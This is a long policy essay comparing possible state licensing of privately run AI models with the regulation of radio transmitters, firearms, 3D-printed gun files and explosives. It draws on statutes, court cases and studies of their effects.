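# Will states regulate privately run AI as they regulate dangerous weapons?

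## What it means to control possession and operation

Governments control a small number of dangerous things by deciding who may hold or use them. A person who keeps certain firearms, explosives or pathogens without permission breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. Whether states will treat privately run AI the same way became a practical question in June 2026, when a US order barred foreign nationals from accessing two of Anthropic's AI models. In response, Anthropic switched both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

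A state can require permission to hold or use a thing, but it can also make other kinds of rules. *Product regulation* sets rules for makers and sellers on how a thing is designed, tested or sold. *Possession control* makes it unlawful to hold the thing without permission, whatever the holder does with it. *Operation control* makes it unlawful to run or use it without permission. *Transfer control* restricts selling, giving, publishing or exporting the thing, but does not stop existing holders from keeping or using it. *Conduct law* punishes a harmful act, whatever tool was used.

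### One radio transmitter, five kinds of rule

A single British statute, the *Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006*, contains all five. It regulates radio transmitters, which are *dual-use*, meaning that they have both civilian and military or criminal uses. Hobbyists use them to talk to each other, but an illegal broadcaster's homemade transmitter can disrupt air traffic control, according to *Rules on using radio equipment* by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which grants the licences.

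| Kind of rule | What the Act provides | Whom it binds | When the offence is complete | What the prosecution must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product regulation | Ofcom sets technical limits, for instance on radiated energy, and can forbid a firm to sell equipment that exceeds them | Manufacturer, assembler or importer | When the firm sells, hires out or advertises in defiance of Ofcom's notice | The notice and the sale or offer |
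| Possession control | Ofcom can make a "restriction order" on having custody or control of a class of equipment | Anyone who has it | As soon as the person has it without Ofcom's authority | That the equipment falls in the class and the person had it without authority or reasonable excuse |
| Operation control | Nobody may install or use a transmitter without a licence or an exemption | Anyone who installs or uses it | On installation or first use | Unlicensed installation or use; no interference need follow |
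| Transfer control | A restriction order can also cover selling, hiring out, advertising or importing | Seller, hirer or importer | At the offer, even if nobody buys | The offer, sale or import, without authority |
| Conduct law | Nobody may use any apparatus for the purpose of interfering with radio | Everyone, licensed or not | On use for that purpose | The purpose |

How early the police can act depends on when the offence is complete. Under conduct law, they must wait until someone uses the equipment to interfere, and then prove the motive in court. Under operation control, they can act once the transmitter is on the air without a licence, whether or not it has disturbed anybody. Under possession control, they can act when they find the equipment, even if nobody is using it. But the earlier the police can act, the more the law covers people who would never have done any harm. Consistent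 with this, the penalties that Parliament set in 2006 are lightest for possession. Holding equipment against a restriction order carries only a fine. Unlicensed transmission carries up to 51 weeks in prison, or two years if the purpose was broadcasting, and deliberate interference carries up to two years.

Ofcom may make a restriction order only with a minister's approval, and the Act does not by itself ban anyone from owning a transmitter. It contains a narrower possession offence, which applies where the holder intends to use the equipment unlawfully, or knows or has reasonable cause to believe that someone else intends to. This is much harder to prove than bare possession, because a search can turn up the transmitter but the police have to find evidence of the unlawful intention elsewhere.

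Control over the use of radio equipment is also far narrower in practice than in principle. Section 8 of the Act, as amended, requires Ofcom to exempt any class of equipment whose use is unlikely to cause undue interference, endanger life or cause other listed harms. Because of these exemptions, people can use wi-fi, cordless phones and car alarms without a licence.

### What a licensing regime consists of

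India has gone further and now controls the possession of radios generally. Section 3 of its *Telecommunications Act, 2023*, in force since 23 June 2026, requires anyone who intends to possess radio equipment to obtain an authorisation from the central government, subject to exemptions. The detailed rules followed on 8 July. As summarised by the Indian law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), they contain most of the elements a state can use to control possession or operation.

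The main control is the authorisation of the person. Only certain applicants qualify, including companies, registered traders and government bodies, and the authorisation states whether they may deal in equipment or only test and demonstrate it. For firms that manufacture, import or sell, the government may also require a background check, which the rules call security vetting. The applicant must then register the equipment by declaring its make, model, quantity and the address where it will stay, and must afterwards keep an inventory. The holder must immediately report any loss, theft or suspected misuse. A dealer may pass equipment only to someone who also has an authorisation or an exemption. If the government revokes an authorisation, the holder has two months to dispose of the stock.

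The final rules do not require safe storage. The 2025 draft came close to doing so, because officials would have assessed the safety of the premises before granting an authorisation.

Indian law comes close to an outright ban on jammers, devices that block signals. Section 48 of the Telecommunications Act forbids anyone to possess or use one without government permission. Britain controls jammers mainly by other means. Ofcom does not license their use, prosecutes anyone who uses one, and enforces product rules against the firms that supply them.

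Licences and background checks control who may have an item. Registration lets an inspector compare what an owner has with what is on record, and a duty to report loss means the police are told when something goes missing. Safe storage protects more against theft than against misuse by the owner. How much these rules matter to the public depends on the exemptions, and India's are wide. Amateur operators need no separate authorisation, and neither do ordinary telephone subscribers with proof of their subscription.

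Most of these controls rely on officials being able to count the objects they regulate. A count would reveal a stolen transmitter but not a stolen computer file, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

### Whom the state can bind when a model runs

The essential part of an AI model is a file containing its *model weights*, the numbers the model learns in training. Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that the weights are random before training, and that by the end of it the program can write software or pass a bar exam. Whoever has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The processing power needed to train or run it is called *compute*, which a person or firm can own or rent from a cloud company. So which party a state can bind depends on who holds the weights and whose machine they run on.

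With a *hosted model*, the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers reach them over the internet. The provider can identify and close each account, so one letter to Anthropic could cut off every customer. A close parallel in radio law is the femtocell, a small base station that a telephone customer installs at home and the network operator controls remotely. The customer needs no licence because the operator is responsible for the device.

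Many AI providers rent their machines from another company, which the state could also regulate. In January 2024, after two US senators had proposed licences for advanced AI, Smith used Microsoft and OpenAI to show how the scheme might work. Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would hold one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The customers would not need a licence.

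An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Smith's example is Meta's Llama models. Before release, the state can restrict the publisher. After release, it can still ban further sharing, though it may not be able to enforce the ban. But no transfer control applies to people who simply keep or run a copy they already have, so regulating them would require a rule on possession or operation.

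If someone runs a downloaded model on rented compute, the cloud company could enforce the rules. The usual proposal is modelled on the *know-your-customer* checks that banks use against money laundering. In the version described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), cloud companies would verify the identity of large customers, log their use, refuse unverified customers compute above a set threshold and report suspicious activity to a regulator. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the checks would also cover the customer's beneficial owners, key personnel and stated purpose. The same paper describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without looking at data or code. A customer can get round this by splitting the work among several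 providers or countries.

Chip-hours also reveal little about what the customer is doing. To find out, the provider would have to examine the content of the work or its pattern, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises doubts about both. Monitoring content at the necessary scale may not be lawful or commercially viable. Monitoring patterns works only if misuse takes so much compute that it stands out from ordinary business, and there is no guarantee that it will. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the intrusion is much greater when the provider watches individual queries as well as large training runs.

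When users run a model on their own hardware, even this intermediary is absent, and the cloud companies' records do not cover their machines. Alexander, cited in *Beyond Training*, concludes that capable open-weight models have made control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete. A state could still restrict chip sales, but to reach someone who already has both the chips and the weights, it would have to make it an offence for individuals to hold or run the model, and here AI control would most resemble gun control.

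### Export control, prior restraint and capability thresholds

*Export control* is a licensing rule on sending goods, software or technology abroad or releasing them to foreign persons. It can apply even when nothing crosses a border, because US law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as a *deemed export*. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the letter that withdrew the June 2026 order, which accordingly covered "export, reexport, or in-country transfer, including deemed export or deemed reexport". Export control is a type of transfer control, but with a hosted model it can work as operation control, since a customer who loses access can no longer run the model.

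*Prior restraint* is a government ban on speech before the speaker publishes it, and US courts presume such bans unconstitutional. When the dangerous thing is also a text, such as computer code or a set of instructions, a government that forbids people to share it may have to defend the rule as a restriction on speech.

A *capability threshold* is a measurable level above which a control applies, such as the length of an encryption key, the concentration of a chemical, or the number of computing operations used to train a model. India's radio rules set one at 100 milliwatts. Any firm testing radio equipment must avoid interfering with others, and a firm testing above that power must also comply with the terms of an official spectrum assignment.

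Training compute, the most common basis for thresholds in AI proposals, is less directly connected to harm than radiated power is to interference. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that no research finding ties that number to catastrophic risk. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released the same month as the veto, which almost certainly fell below the threshold yet outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. Models of this type also improve when they use more compute while answering, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. As compute gets cheaper, a threshold that once covered only the most advanced models comes to cover ordinary ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan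 doubt that updating the threshold will fix a measure that tracks capability less and less well.

### The questions to ask of each case

Comparing the histories of guns, explosives, nuclear material, pathogens and cryptography with one another, and with AI, requires asking the same questions about each.

Controls differ in what triggered them. A state that acts after an attack or an accident has a different kind of evidence from one that acts on a forecast, and it usually persuades the public more easily.

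The state regulated radio by controlling the transmitter and the act of transmitting. For AI, it could control, for example, the chip, the weights, the user's account or the developing company, and each choice would put the burden on different people.

Radio transmitters are among the easiest objects for officials to find and count, because an unlicensed one is detectable whenever somebody uses it. Ofcom helps the police to identify sources of interference. A model running on a computer in a spare room sends out no such signal.

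Owners, manufacturers, researchers, civil-liberties groups and foreign governments may all resist controls on possession and operation, but for different reasons. A manufacturer who fears lost sales may settle for a lighter rule, which someone defending a constitutional right has less reason to accept.

Governments soften rules before adopting them, as India did when it dropped a five-year bar on new applications from anyone whose authorisation it had cancelled for a breach. They also repeal rules or stop enforcing them. Even a rule that survives and that people obey may have done little to reduce the harm, and whether it did is generally the hardest of these outcomes to establish.

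## Firearms, and the computer files that print them

Gun laws are the most familiar form of possession control. Since 1920, Britain has made it a crime to keep a pistol or rifle without police permission. US federal law restricts a few types of gun and a few classes of person, and places few restrictions on other owners. Since 2013, American officials have tried to control the computer files that let a 3D printer make a gun. Files are harder to control than guns because anyone who downloads one can share perfect copies.

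### Britain's police certificate

According to *Gun Control* (Cramer and Olson, 2009), as late as 1920 an adult in Britain without a criminal record could buy a rifle, shotgun or pistol and carry it concealed. The Pistols Act 1903 covered only the sale of handguns and was meant mainly to stop shops selling them to children.

Under the Firearms Act 1920, a person could be penalised simply for having a firearm or ammunition unless he held a certificate from the chief officer of police where he lived, as a later Home Secretary, Sir John Gilmour, told Parliament (Hansard, 1932). Possession with intent to endanger life carried a sentence of up to 20 years. The police chief granted a certificate if he was satisfied that the applicant had "a good reason" for wanting one, and a refused applicant could go to the local court.

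The Home Secretary, Edward Shortt, presented this to the House of Commons as a measure against crime. He said it would keep revolvers from criminals and "weak-minded persons", and reminded members of the armed hold-ups of post offices over the previous 12 or 15 months (Hansard, 1920). One member, Mr Kiley, doubted that it would work, because a burglar who wanted a gun could steal one from a dealer. Another, Lieutenant-Commander Kenworthy, thought the 1903 Act was enough if the police enforced it, and objected to letting the police, rather than magistrates, judge who was fit to own a gun.

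Cramer and Olson looked for the government's motive in cabinet papers declassified in 1970 and in the diaries of Thomas Jones, a senior cabinet official. They found that ministers feared a revolution. In January 1920 the head of the army warned that restoring order in an emergency would take at least 40,000 troops, and that by March Britain would have only 25,000, many of them barely trained. At a conference on 2 February, ministers heard that 700 rifles were hidden in Liverpool. Walter Long, a minister, said "A Bill is needed for licensing persons to bear arms", and Shortt answered that the Home Office had one ready. The government introduced its bill in the House of Lords on 31 March.

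The choice of weapons also suggests that the Act was aimed at unrest. In England and Wales it covered rifles and pistols but not shotguns. Criminals preferred guns that were easier to conceal than rifles, but insurgents facing soldiers would need a rifle's range.

Cramer and Olson are sceptical of gun control in general, and they concede that no document ties the February conference to the bill. The Home Office had wanted tighter pistol laws since 1911. In 1918 an official committee proposed that police chiefs decide who could own a gun, because it worried about surplus army weapons reaching rebels in the empire and anarchists in the cities. Earl Winterton, who supported the bill, told the Commons that it was aimed partly at "persons ill-disposed against the State", according to Hansard. The historian Catherine Fletcher also attributes the Act partly to the authorities' fears for social order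 after the war. Crime was probably a real motive, but fear of unrest better explains why ministers acted in 1920 and why they included rifles.

The Commons approved the bill by 254 votes to 6. By November, according to Hansard, a member complained that police in some counties were using a registration law to take revolvers and rifles away from respectable citizens. Shortt replied that he had received a few complaints and would send the police instructions. Such disputes were likely because the wording let each police chief decide what counted as a good reason.

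Britain banned most handguns after a shooting at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland. On 13 March 1996 Thomas Hamilton killed sixteen children and their teacher with guns he held lawfully under a police certificate. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the police should have revoked the certificate. He would have let target shooters keep their handguns if they disabled them between uses, and suggested a ban only if that proved unworkable. Parliament went further in 1997, when a Conservative government banned handguns above .22 calibre and the Labour government that replaced it banned the rest, with narrow exceptions. Owners handed in about 162,000 handguns and received compensation. The police could enforce the ban because 77 years of certificates had given them a list of lawful owners.

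It is much less clear whether the ban reduced gun crime. Recorded handgun offences in England and Wales rose for several years afterwards and then fell, but the police changed how they counted crimes during that time. The ban took guns from people with certificates, and most criminals who used handguns had never held a certificate. Massacres like Dunblane were too rare, both before and after the ban, for their number to show whether it worked.

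### A tax, a register and a list of prohibited persons

The US Congress has no general power to regulate what people own, so in 1934, after years of gangland shootings, it used its power to tax to restrict guns. The National Firearms Act put a $200 tax, then a prohibitive sum, on making or transferring machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and silencers. It also required owners to register them with the federal government. The original bill covered ordinary handguns too, but Congress removed them before passing it.

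The Gun Control Act of 1968, which followed the assassinations of Martin Luther King Jr and Robert Kennedy, bars certain classes of people from possessing any gun, including convicted felons, fugitives, unlawful drug users and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. Everyone else may possess a gun without a federal licence.

In 1986 Congress went beyond registration and banned civilians from possessing any machine gun that was not lawfully owned and registered before 19 May of that year. Existing owners kept theirs and may still sell them with federal approval, but the supply is fixed, and a legal machine gun now costs tens of thousands of dollars.

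Congress has since weakened the 1934 Act. A budget law signed in July 2025 cut the $200 tax to zero for silencers and short-barrelled guns from January 2026, but kept it for machine guns and explosive devices. Owners must still register all of them. Gun-rights groups have sued, arguing that a register created to collect a tax has no constitutional basis once there is no tax to collect. If they win, the government will have to justify the register under another power, most likely Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce.

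The Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects a right to keep and bear arms, now limits every kind of rule on gun possession. The leading case came from Washington, DC, where the council voted in 1976 to ban handguns. Some members admitted that the ban would do little; Cramer and Olson quote one who said it would not take guns off the streets. The city had barely enforced its earlier rules. Of 184 people convicted of a first gun-possession offence in one six-month period, 14 went to jail.

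In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. It held that the amendment protects an individual's right to own a gun for self-defence, and that a city could not forbid the weapon Americans most often choose to defend their homes. It added that bans on possession by felons and the mentally ill remained presumptively lawful, and that the right did not cover "dangerous and unusual weapons". This left the 1968 list and the machine-gun freeze in place for the time being.

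*New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022) changed how courts test gun laws. Judges had been weighing a law's benefits to public safety against the burden on gun owners. The Supreme Court told them to ask instead whether the law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. It then struck down New York's rule that applicants for a licence to carry a handgun must show "proper cause", a special need. States could generally keep licences that officials must grant to anyone who meets fixed criteria. An American version of the British certificate, which requires a "good reason" and gives the police discretion, would therefore be very hard to defend.

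The historical test is looser than it first appeared. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court let Congress disarm people under domestic-violence restraining orders because the principle behind the law was old, even though no founding-era statute matched it. The same year, a federal appeals court upheld Maryland's law requiring a licence to buy a handgun. Still, under *Bruen*, a gun law is not constitutional merely because strong evidence shows that it saves lives.

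### Whether licensing gun buyers reduces deaths

The best-known American evidence comes from two states that changed their laws in opposite directions. Since October 1995, Connecticut has required a permit to buy a handgun, which involves a background check and a safety course. Missouri had a similar law from 1921 and repealed it in 2007.

*Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) estimates what would have happened in Connecticut without the law. It compares the state with a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted average of other states chosen so that its homicide rate tracked the real state's before 1995. Over the following ten years, the real state had about 40 per cent fewer gun homicides than the synthetic one. Homicides by other means showed no comparable drop, as one would expect if the permit law was responsible.

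Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014) compared Missouri's homicide rate before and after repeal with trends elsewhere, adjusting for unemployment, policing and other influences. Gun homicides rose by about a quarter in the first three years, while other homicides did not rise. Police also began recovering more guns from crimes soon after shops had sold them, which suggests that traffickers and people with criminal records could buy guns more easily.

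McCourt and colleagues (2020), a team that included several of the same researchers, re-estimated the effects in both states using data up to 2017. They put Connecticut's reduction in gun homicides at 28 per cent, down from 40, and Missouri's increase at 47 per cent, nearly double the earlier estimate. Gun suicides were about a third lower than expected in Connecticut and nearly a quarter higher in Missouri. The homicide estimates kept the same direction, but they changed so much that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

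There are other reasons for caution. The original synthetic Connecticut consisted mostly of Rhode Island, a small state where a few dozen killings can shift the rate. Missouri widened its self-defence law the same year it repealed its permit requirement. The longer Missouri data also include the years after 2014, when killings rose sharply in St Louis for reasons that may have had little to do with a repeal seven years earlier.

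RAND, an American research organisation, grades the evidence on many kinds of gun law in *The Science of Gun Policy* (fourth edition, 2024). Among restrictions, it gives its strongest grade to laws that make owners store guns out of children's reach, but not to licensing. Few states have adopted or dropped a permit law in the period with good data, so researchers have two main cases and can't easily separate the law's effect from everything else that happened in those states. Cramer and Olson wrote in 2009 that nobody had proved that any American gun law reduced violent crime. That claim is too sweeping now, but the evidence for licensing is only suggestive.

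These studies also provide little evidence about possession control in the strict sense. A permit to purchase applies when somebody acquires a handgun, so Connecticut residents who already owned one in 1995 did not have to apply. The permit is a form of transfer control, though it checks the buyer as carefully as a possession licence would.

### The federal dispute over gun files

All of these laws depend on most guns coming from a factory through a dealer, who can check the buyer and record the sale. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a small company in Texas, published files for a plastic single-shot pistol called the Liberator, which people could print at home. A pistol printed this way had no serial number, and no dealer had a record of it.

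Within days the State Department, which then licensed exports of most firearms, wrote to the company that the files might be "technical data" about weapons and told it to remove them while officials decided. Officials regarded posting the files as an export because foreigners could download them. The company complied, but by then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies remained on other websites.

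Defense Distributed sued in 2015, calling the licensing requirement a prior restraint on speech. A federal judge in Texas refused to suspend the requirement while the case went on, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his decision, two votes to one. The majority compared the possible harms without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that waiting would harm Defense Distributed only temporarily, while files published during the case would stay online even if the company lost, permanently damaging national security.

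In 2018, under President Trump, the State Department settled, agreeing to let the company publish and to pay nearly $40,000 towards its legal costs. A group of states sued at once, and on 31 July, the day before the planned release, Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the change. He cancelled it in 2019 because the department had not given Congress the notice the law required, and had not explained why files it had called a threat to national security for five years no longer were one.

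In January 2020 the administration tried to reach a similar result by moving most civilian firearms from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's, which is generally more lenient towards published information. But Commerce requires a licence to post openly on the internet certain files that are ready for a printer to turn into a gun's frame or receiver. Lasnik blocked the transfer as it applied to gun files. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed him, two votes to one, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the government's decisions about what belongs on the State Department's list. This left a narrower federal control on open posting, which did not affect people who already had the files.

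### New Jersey's offence and the Third Circuit

States acted without waiting for the federal government. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, and that the legislature made distributing gun files a crime later that year. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) writes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the company responded by taking the files off its website and spending the autumn mailing them to customers on USB drives.

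The law, passed in November 2018, creates two offences. The first, an operation control, bars anyone except a registered or licensed manufacturer from using a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The second, a transfer control on files, bars anyone from distributing, to a person in New Jersey who is not such a manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make either. Neither provision bans merely having the files.

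Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020, but it now refuses to supply them to people outside the United States and to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. So the state has changed how the best-known publisher behaves without stopping it from supplying most of the country.

The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the law, and the courts spent years deciding where the case belonged. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit ruled that a Texas judge should not have sent it to New Jersey and told him to ask for it back, but the New Jersey court declined. On 12 February 2026 a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the whole complaint.

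The Second Amendment claim failed for lack of standing, because the complaint did not allege that anyone had tried and failed to print a gun. The panel also rejected the argument that "may be used" is too vague. The statute applies only to certain kinds of digital file, and whether a particular file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact for a jury. The company had conceded that the law plainly covered some of what it published.

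The harder question was whether the files are speech. Earlier appeals courts had treated some computer code as expression, beginning with Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, and Defense Distributed argued that all code therefore qualifies. Krause held that the First Amendment's protection of speech can cover code but does not automatically do so. It does not cover "purely functional" code with no expressive purpose or use. Anyone claiming the protection must show that the particular use the law restricts communicates ideas. Krause held that courts should consider the code's technical nature, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code, its purpose and what, if anything, it communicates.

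Krause's main argument was that almost any act can teach somebody something. A bank robbery can show others how to rob a bank, but that does not make it speech. Similarly, a computer virus's author has no right to spread it just because people might learn from it. One of the earlier courts had compared code to a musical score, which few people can read but which musicians use to communicate. Krause answered that playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She thought code was closer to navigational charts, which courts have treated as technical tools even though they are full of information.

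The panel did not apply this test to the gun files because the complaint was not detailed enough. It listed many types of file without specifying which ones the law forbade. The law clearly did not forbid some of them, such as text files about federal gun laws. The company also claimed that every file had scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", without explaining what any of them expressed. The trial judge had offered the company the chance to add details, but it had refused.

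Each side describes the ruling in its own favor. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the dismissal largely to legal technicalities. Everytown Law, a gun-control group that had supported New Jersey, titled its announcement *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. That title overstates the ruling, because a publisher with a better-drafted complaint could still win. The foundation's account is also only partly right, because the panel did decide that the burden lies with the publisher. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling also offers technology companies some benefit, because it confirms that code can be protected speech. It is uncertain how much that would help a publisher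 of model weights, since weights are much harder for a person to read than source code.

Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argue that the Third Circuit has split from other appeals courts, and that code which communicates something should be covered without any further showing. New Jersey at first waived its right to reply. The justices asked for a response on 24 September and the state filed one on 25 November, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's official record of filings, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). At least one justice therefore thought the petition worth a closer look, but the Court turns down most petitions even after asking for a response. By early December it had not announced whether it would hear this one.

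### The state laws of 2026

Three states passed laws on printed guns in 2026, and each chose a different point at which to intervene.

Colorado's new law prohibits using a 3D printer to make a firearm or firearm component. A first offence is a misdemeanour, and any later one is a felony. The law adds to a 2023 ban on possessing guns without serial numbers. The sponsors' statement, EIN Presswire's *CO Dems’ Bill to Prohibit 3D Printing of Ghost Guns*, justifies the law with national figures. Between 2016 and 2021, police reported recovering more than 45,000 privately made guns, nearly 700 of them in investigations of homicide or attempted homicide. Those figures show a real problem with untraceable guns, but they include guns assembled from kits and don't count printed guns separately.

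New York restricts the files themselves under a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 May as part of the state budget. The law bans selling or distributing gun-design files. According to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026), it also bans possessing them with intent to make guns or certain gun parts without a manufacturer's licence. As with the similar offence in Britain's radio law, the police must prove intent as well as possession, so a journalist or curious person does not break the law merely by having a file.

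The same New York law will eventually require 3D printers sold in the state to include technology that blocks the printing of illegal guns, but a task force must first recommend standards. The law also requires police agencies to report every printed gun they recover, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026). Those reports should provide the figures that Colorado's sponsors lacked.

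California relies on product regulation alone, and that regulation may never take effect. Assembly Bill 2047, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September, envisages printers that check each file with a detection algorithm and do not start if the file would produce a gun or a part that turns a gun into a machine gun. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) reports that ASTM International, a private body that writes industrial standards, must first publish a standard for such technology. The state's Department of Justice must then decide whether the standard shows that blocking is feasible. It has up to two years after that to issue rules, and the restriction on sales begins a year later. If ASTM has published no standard by July 2029, the department may stop checking for one.

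Earlier, stricter versions of the bill would have made manufacturers certify every model, created a public list of certified printers and set civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Legislators later removed many of these requirements, and the final law lets the department decide whether manufacturers may certify their own machines. Legislators also dropped an exemption for industrial printers, so the rule could eventually cover machines sold only to aerospace or medical firms. While the bill was pending, David Tobin, who runs an organisation for community manufacturing, objected that it would burden everyone who uses a 3D printer in order to ban things that are already illegal. He wanted the state to enforce its existing laws instead, as *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* reported.

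Nobody yet knows whether software can reliably block 3D printers from making gun parts. It would have to judge a part by its shape, and many gun components are ordinary-looking tubes, springs and brackets. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports concerns that it could mistake common machine parts for gun parts. New York and California are two of the country's most populous states, as ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) noted while California's bill was pending, so a manufacturer that has to install blocking software for them may find it simpler to install it everywhere. But California's rule would cover only new sales, so people who already own a printer could keep using it as before.

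## Explosives and their ingredients

Explosives law first covered safety in factories and later extended to people who merely held explosives or bought the ingredients, which regulators call *precursors*. Many precursors are chemicals that farmers, beauticians and swimming-pool firms buy for their work, so a state can't treat everyone who has them as a suspect.

### Britain moves from the factory to the suspicious holder

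Britain's Explosives Act 1875 was mainly a safety law. It confined manufacture to lawful factories and storage to approved places, but made generous exceptions for private users. The UK Supreme Court recounted in *R v Copeland* (2020) that anyone could make a small quantity for a chemical experiment or keep up to 30 pounds of gunpowder for private use. An 1861 statute punished people who held explosives in order to commit serious crimes, but prosecutors had to prove that intention.

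Irish republicans known as Fenians began bombing targets in British cities in 1881. In March 1883 a bomb damaged government offices in Whitehall, and in early April police discovered an explosives workshop in Birmingham. Parliament passed a new law within days.

Section 4 of the *Explosive Substances Act 1883*, which is still in force, makes it an offence to make or knowingly possess an explosive in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that it is not for a "lawful object". The accused has a defence if they can show that it was. The Act defines explosives to include the materials for making them, so ordinary chemicals can be enough for a charge if the circumstances are suspicious.

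In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove every part of the offence, and a jury with a reasonable doubt must acquit. Under Section 4, the prosecution must first prove that the accused knowingly had the explosive and that the circumstances were suspicious. The accused must then prove a lawful purpose on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). If the prosecution has proved its part and the jury cannot decide what the explosive was for, it must convict.

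In 1971 Lord MacDermott, a Northern Irish judge, described this as a compromise. Parliament did not ban bare possession, but it also did not make prosecutors prove an unlawful purpose, which often only the holder knows. Britain's radio law, by contrast, leaves that burden with the prosecution. In return, the 1883 Act let the accused and their spouses give evidence at the trial, which the ordinary law of the time did not allow.

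Courts have accepted self-defence as a lawful object, even for a man who made petrol bombs because he feared that rioters would attack his property again. Making them broke the 1875 Act but didn't make his purpose unlawful. The accused must still point to a definite purpose that the law allows, and merely having no criminal purpose is not enough.

*Copeland* tested how definite a lawful purpose must be. In 2018 police searched the Coventry home of a young autistic man with no convictions and found a small amount of home-made high explosive and manuals on making explosives. He said that a film about bomb disposal had inspired him to learn by experiment, and he had filmed earlier explosions in his back garden. The trial judge ruled that this could not be a defence even if true, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

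The UK Supreme Court reversed them by three votes to two. Lord Sales, for the majority, held that experimentation and self-education can be lawful objects. He pointed out that the 1875 Act had allowed private experiments and that a chemistry teacher charged under section 4 would need the same defence. The prosecution could still defeat the defence at trial, for example by showing that the man knew his experiments would injure others or was reckless about the risk. The dissenting judges thought "experimentation" too vague, because it left unclear how the man would set off explosives in a back garden without endangering anyone. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) now follows the majority in its guidance for prosecutors.

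"Lawful object" is an easier test than the "good reason" that British police require for a firearms certificate. In an earlier case, counsel for a man who had built a pipe bomb out of curiosity conceded that he could not have shown a good reason for it. But a gun owner learns whether the police chief accepts his reason before he acquires the gun, while an experimenter accused under section 4 learns whether a jury accepts his only after he has been arrested. The maximum sentence under the *Explosive Substances Act 1883* was originally 14 years' penal servitude and is now life imprisonment. The main safeguard against trivial prosecutions is that the Attorney General, the government's chief law officer, must consent to each prosecution in England and Wales.

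### American permits

The United States has relied more on permits. In October 1917, six months after entering the First World War, Congress required a federal licence to make, sell, store, use or possess explosives. German agents had blown up a munitions depot in New York harbour the previous year, and officials feared more sabotage. The law also covered ingredients. It applied only in wartime, and the government revived it for the Second World War.

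Title XI of the Organized Crime Control Act of 1970 created a permanent system after a wave of political and criminal bombings. It required manufacturers, importers and dealers to hold federal licences, and set storage rules. It also barred largely the same groups of people as the 1968 gun law from receiving explosives that had crossed state lines. Users needed a federal permit to buy explosives in one state and take them to another, but not to buy from a dealer in their own state.

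Congress closed that gap after the attacks of September 2001. Under the Safe Explosives Act of 2002, anyone who receives explosives needs a federal licence or permit, even when buyer and seller are in the same state. Occasional users can get a limited permit for up to six purchases a year within their own state. Officials check the backgrounds of applicants and of employees who will handle the explosives.

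These permits mainly control acquisition, and they don't cover some materials that bombers often use. Federal law exempts gunpowder for sporting use, including up to 50 pounds of black powder for antique guns. Yet *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a study by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, found that a substantial majority of American explosives incidents involved commercial explosives, gunpowder or firework-type fillings. It suggested that the ease of getting these materials legally may be the reason.

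The permits also do not cover most precursors. Shops sell target-shooting kits whose ingredients become explosive only when the customer mixes them. The federal explosives agency does not regulate the sale or use of these kits because the separate ingredients do not meet the legal definition of an explosive. Some states restrict the kits.

### How the European Union divides the public from professionals

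The European Union's Regulation 98/2013, which applied from September 2014, restricted the public's access to certain explosives precursors. It gave people who already had them until March 2016 to use up or dispose of their stock. National governments could still let members of the public have these chemicals by issuing licences or, in some cases, by recording sales in a register.

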